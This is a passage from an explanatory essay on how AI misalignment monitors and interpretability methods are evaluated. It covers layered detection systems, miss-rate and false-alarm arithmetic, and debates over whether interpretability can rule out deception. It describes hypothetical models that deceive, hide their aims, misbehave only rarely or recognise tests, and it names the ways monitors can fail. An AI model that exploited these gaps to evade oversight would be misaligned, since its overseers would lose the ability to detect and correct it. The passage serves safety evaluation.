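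OpenAI also uses several kinds of monitor in sequence, starting with probes on activations, followed by a model that reviews the activity, then AI investigators and finally people (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). The company tests this system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has testers try to evade detection.

A monitor can work without a correct mechanistic account. A probe that detects deception through an accidental clue is still useful as long as the clue is present. Its users mainly need to know how often it misses real cases and raises false alarms.

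Suppose a monitor catches all of 100 independent cases of misbehaviour. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The monitor could therefore still miss about 3% of such cases. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would have to catch about 3,000 independent cases without a miss. If the 100 cases were ten scenarios with ten small variations each, they might provide little more evidence than ten independent cases, for which the bound is 26%.

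The bound also applies only to cases like those in the sample. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A perfect record on its other exercises could not have established the miss rate for that one. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says of monitoring techniques in general that many are new and that their effectiveness and limits are "poorly understood".

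A monitor that catches every positive case may also raise too many false alarms to be practical. If one session in 100,000 involves misbehaviour and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of the rest, it will produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real case. This is one reason to start with a probe that uses little compute and follow it with a more careful review.

### Arguing that a tendency is absent

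To clear a model for release, someone may need to argue that it won't do something dangerous even in untested situations. Ordinary testing can't rule out rare failures. A model that misbehaves in one session in a million has a 90% chance of passing 100,000 random tests, but it would misbehave about ten times over ten million sessions.

The rare sessions may also differ from the tests. One participant in the discussion of *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment* argued that some tests were indistinguishable from real use, so test awareness could not be the main reason for the model's good behaviour. Another replied that this was weak evidence, because a model hiding its aims would do best to misbehave only very rarely.

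A mechanistic account is supposed to justify a conclusion that goes beyond the tested cases. If researchers knew every process by which a model could decide to deceive, they could check those processes without waiting for the rare input that sets one off. Suppose they find a direction that is active whenever the model deceives, and show that a monitor on this direction catches every known case. To conclude that the monitor will catch deception everywhere, they must also assume that:

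- the model has no other way to deceive;
- the direction has the same meaning on unfamiliar inputs;
- the monitor can still read it there;
- training or attempts to suppress the behaviour won't move it elsewhere.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of the four assumptions, and treats them as independent, can be only 66% sure that all four are true. More successful tests on familiar inputs would barely raise that figure, because they provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. The backup heads and the object's influence in the GPT-2 name circuit are reasons for caution, because both surprised researchers even though the model was small and the task was simple.

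Compact proofs avoid the problem in small networks. Even if they worked for large language models, someone would still have to define "does not deceive" precisely enough to prove that a model meets the definition.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more hopeful in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Amodei argued that behaviour is an unreliable guide to deception, much as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find them. The essay's long-term aim was a "brain scan" that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a model. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei was willing to bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years.

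As evidence, Amodei cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some using interpretability tools. This supports using such tools to find leads. But the teams knew that something was wrong, so the exercise could not show how often they would have declared a flawed model safe. Detecting most problems is also a lower standard than ruling out a particular one. As of December 2026, Anthropic's team does not rely on its tools as a primary defence, although the 2027 deadline has not passed.

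Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, doubts that current approaches will ever provide highly reliable checks on superintelligent systems, because interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no known right answers to compare the results with, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. Nanda accepts that a capable system could behave well only for show, but calls it "an isolated demand for rigor" to conclude that only interpretability can be trusted, since interpretability has deep problems of its own. Nanda recommends using it as one of several layers of defence. This view fits Google DeepMind's later turn towards practical tasks.

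Several safety checks help most when they fail on different cases. If a behavioural test and an internal monitor each miss 10% of dangerous cases, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent and 10% when they miss the same cases. Reading activations could add a lot of protection, because a model's misleading reasoning may not affect the monitor and the behavioural test in the same way. Developers can show whether it adds this protection by publishing how often their monitors miss the same cases.

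Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott object to the whole mechanistic approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argue that large models are complex systems, which people are unlikely ever to reduce to understandable parts, and that researchers should start with higher-level patterns instead. Lindsey reports difficulty with complete mechanisms, which supports part of this argument.

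A defender can reply that three of the four uses don't require a complete account. NLAs, too, describe a model's state at a fairly high level without breaking it into parts. But Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative faces the same difficulty with the fourth use. A high-level pattern that holds on every tested input may fail on a rare one, and without an account of what produces the pattern, it is harder to predict which inputs will break it. Barez and colleagues, who take an intermediate position, hope that mechanistic work will improve safety but say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the failures that behavioural methods miss. They also warn that guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

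### What a decision-maker should ask to see

Someone who has to approve a model's release can't repeat the experiments, but can ask for a few specific things:

- **The exact claim and its limits.** "The model does not recognise tests" is too broad. "Readings of test awareness stayed below 5% on these tests, with this tool at this layer" is a claim that someone can check.
- **The result that would have counted against it.** The developer should have written this down, with a threshold, before running the test.
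- **The predictions that failed.** For each one, the developer should say what changed in the explanation and whether the new version has passed a test of its own.
- **The number of independent positive cases.** The developer should report the upper bound on the miss rate, the rate of false alarms and how the cases differ from expected use. Performance on the model's mistakes needs its own figure.
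- **A comparison with the simplest alternative.** If plain search or a linear probe does as well, the explanation has added little to the decision.
- **Tests by people who want the explanation to fail.** An outside team could plant problems in some models, leave others untouched, and not tell the investigators which are which.

An explanation used as a lead for further investigation needs hardly any of the listed evidence, because the investigation will test it. For an explanation used in a monitor, error rates matter most. An explanation of an incident needs experiments whose results competing explanations would have predicted wrongly. An argument that a model lacks a tendency needs all the listed evidence, plus a separate test of each assumption used to extend the conclusion beyond the tested inputs.

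Amodei opposed legally requiring companies to examine their models with interpretability methods while the practice was so undeveloped, but supported requiring them to disclose how they use these methods to test models before release. Such disclosures would be far more useful if they included failed predictions and miss rates. If a developer can't support the assumptions behind a claim that a model lacks a dangerous property, approval has to rest on safeguards that would still work if the claim were false, such as isolating the model from the internet and limiting what it can do without human permission.
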